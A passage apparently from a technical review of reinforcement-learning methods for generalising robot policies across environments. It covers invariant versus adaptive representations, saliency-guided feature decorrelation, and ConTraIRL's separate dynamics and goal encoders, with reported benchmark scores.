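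Pairing histories in this way causes problems when the same actions lead to different outcomes. Deng and Hanna give the example of a gripper that holds an object in reality but lets it slip in the simulator. Training still pulls the two codes together, which they call actively harmful. Replaying the same braking from 50 metres on dry and icy roads would create the same problem, because the car would stop safely on the dry road and crash on the icy one.

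### Relevant features that change

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023) make this a general objection to invariant representations in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation*. A method that removes whatever differs between environments may also remove differences that should affect the decision, such as the length of a robot's arm. They argue that a policy should be invariant to irrelevant features and adapt to relevant ones.

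The method keeps both kinds of feature and tries to break the correlations between them. In one example, heavy objects tend to lie lower than light ones, so a robot may learn to choose its grip by height instead of weight. A classifier learns to recognise which environment an image came from, and its sensitivity to each feature shows which features differ between environments. The algorithm then makes some training examples count more than others, so that these features are no longer correlated with the rest. The policy can then learn how weight affects the best grip without using height as a substitute.

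Huang and colleagues tested agents with robot parameters outside the training range. Summed over five tasks, their method scored 2,253, compared with 1,051 for DBC, which learns invariant representations by grouping states with similar rewards and dynamics. But AMBS, an improved version of DBC, scored 1,858, so invariance by itself can't account for DBC's low score. The results still support keeping the changed features, but the method must also be able to detect the change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that stacking recent frames may not be enough for hidden changes, and suggest inferring these from a little data from the new environment.

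Another answer is to learn separate representations of the dynamics and the goal. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) studies agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour and must then handle a new combination of familiar dynamics and a familiar goal. One encoder learns a representation of the dynamics that is invariant to the goal, and the other does the reverse.

On new combinations of goal and dynamics, the resulting policies achieved 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return on four simulated robots. With a single encoder for both factors, Ant's score fell from 93 to 27 per cent and HalfCheetah's from 95 to 59. The separation was only partial, since a small network could identify the goal from the dynamics code 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When only the dynamics varied, an earlier method with one shared representation did about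 as well.

The encoders received labels for the dynamics and the goal, along with a fifth of the states from one expert trajectory in the new environment. On HalfCheetah, the score was 95 per cent of the expert's return with that sample, 53 per cent with half of it, and 4 per cent with none.
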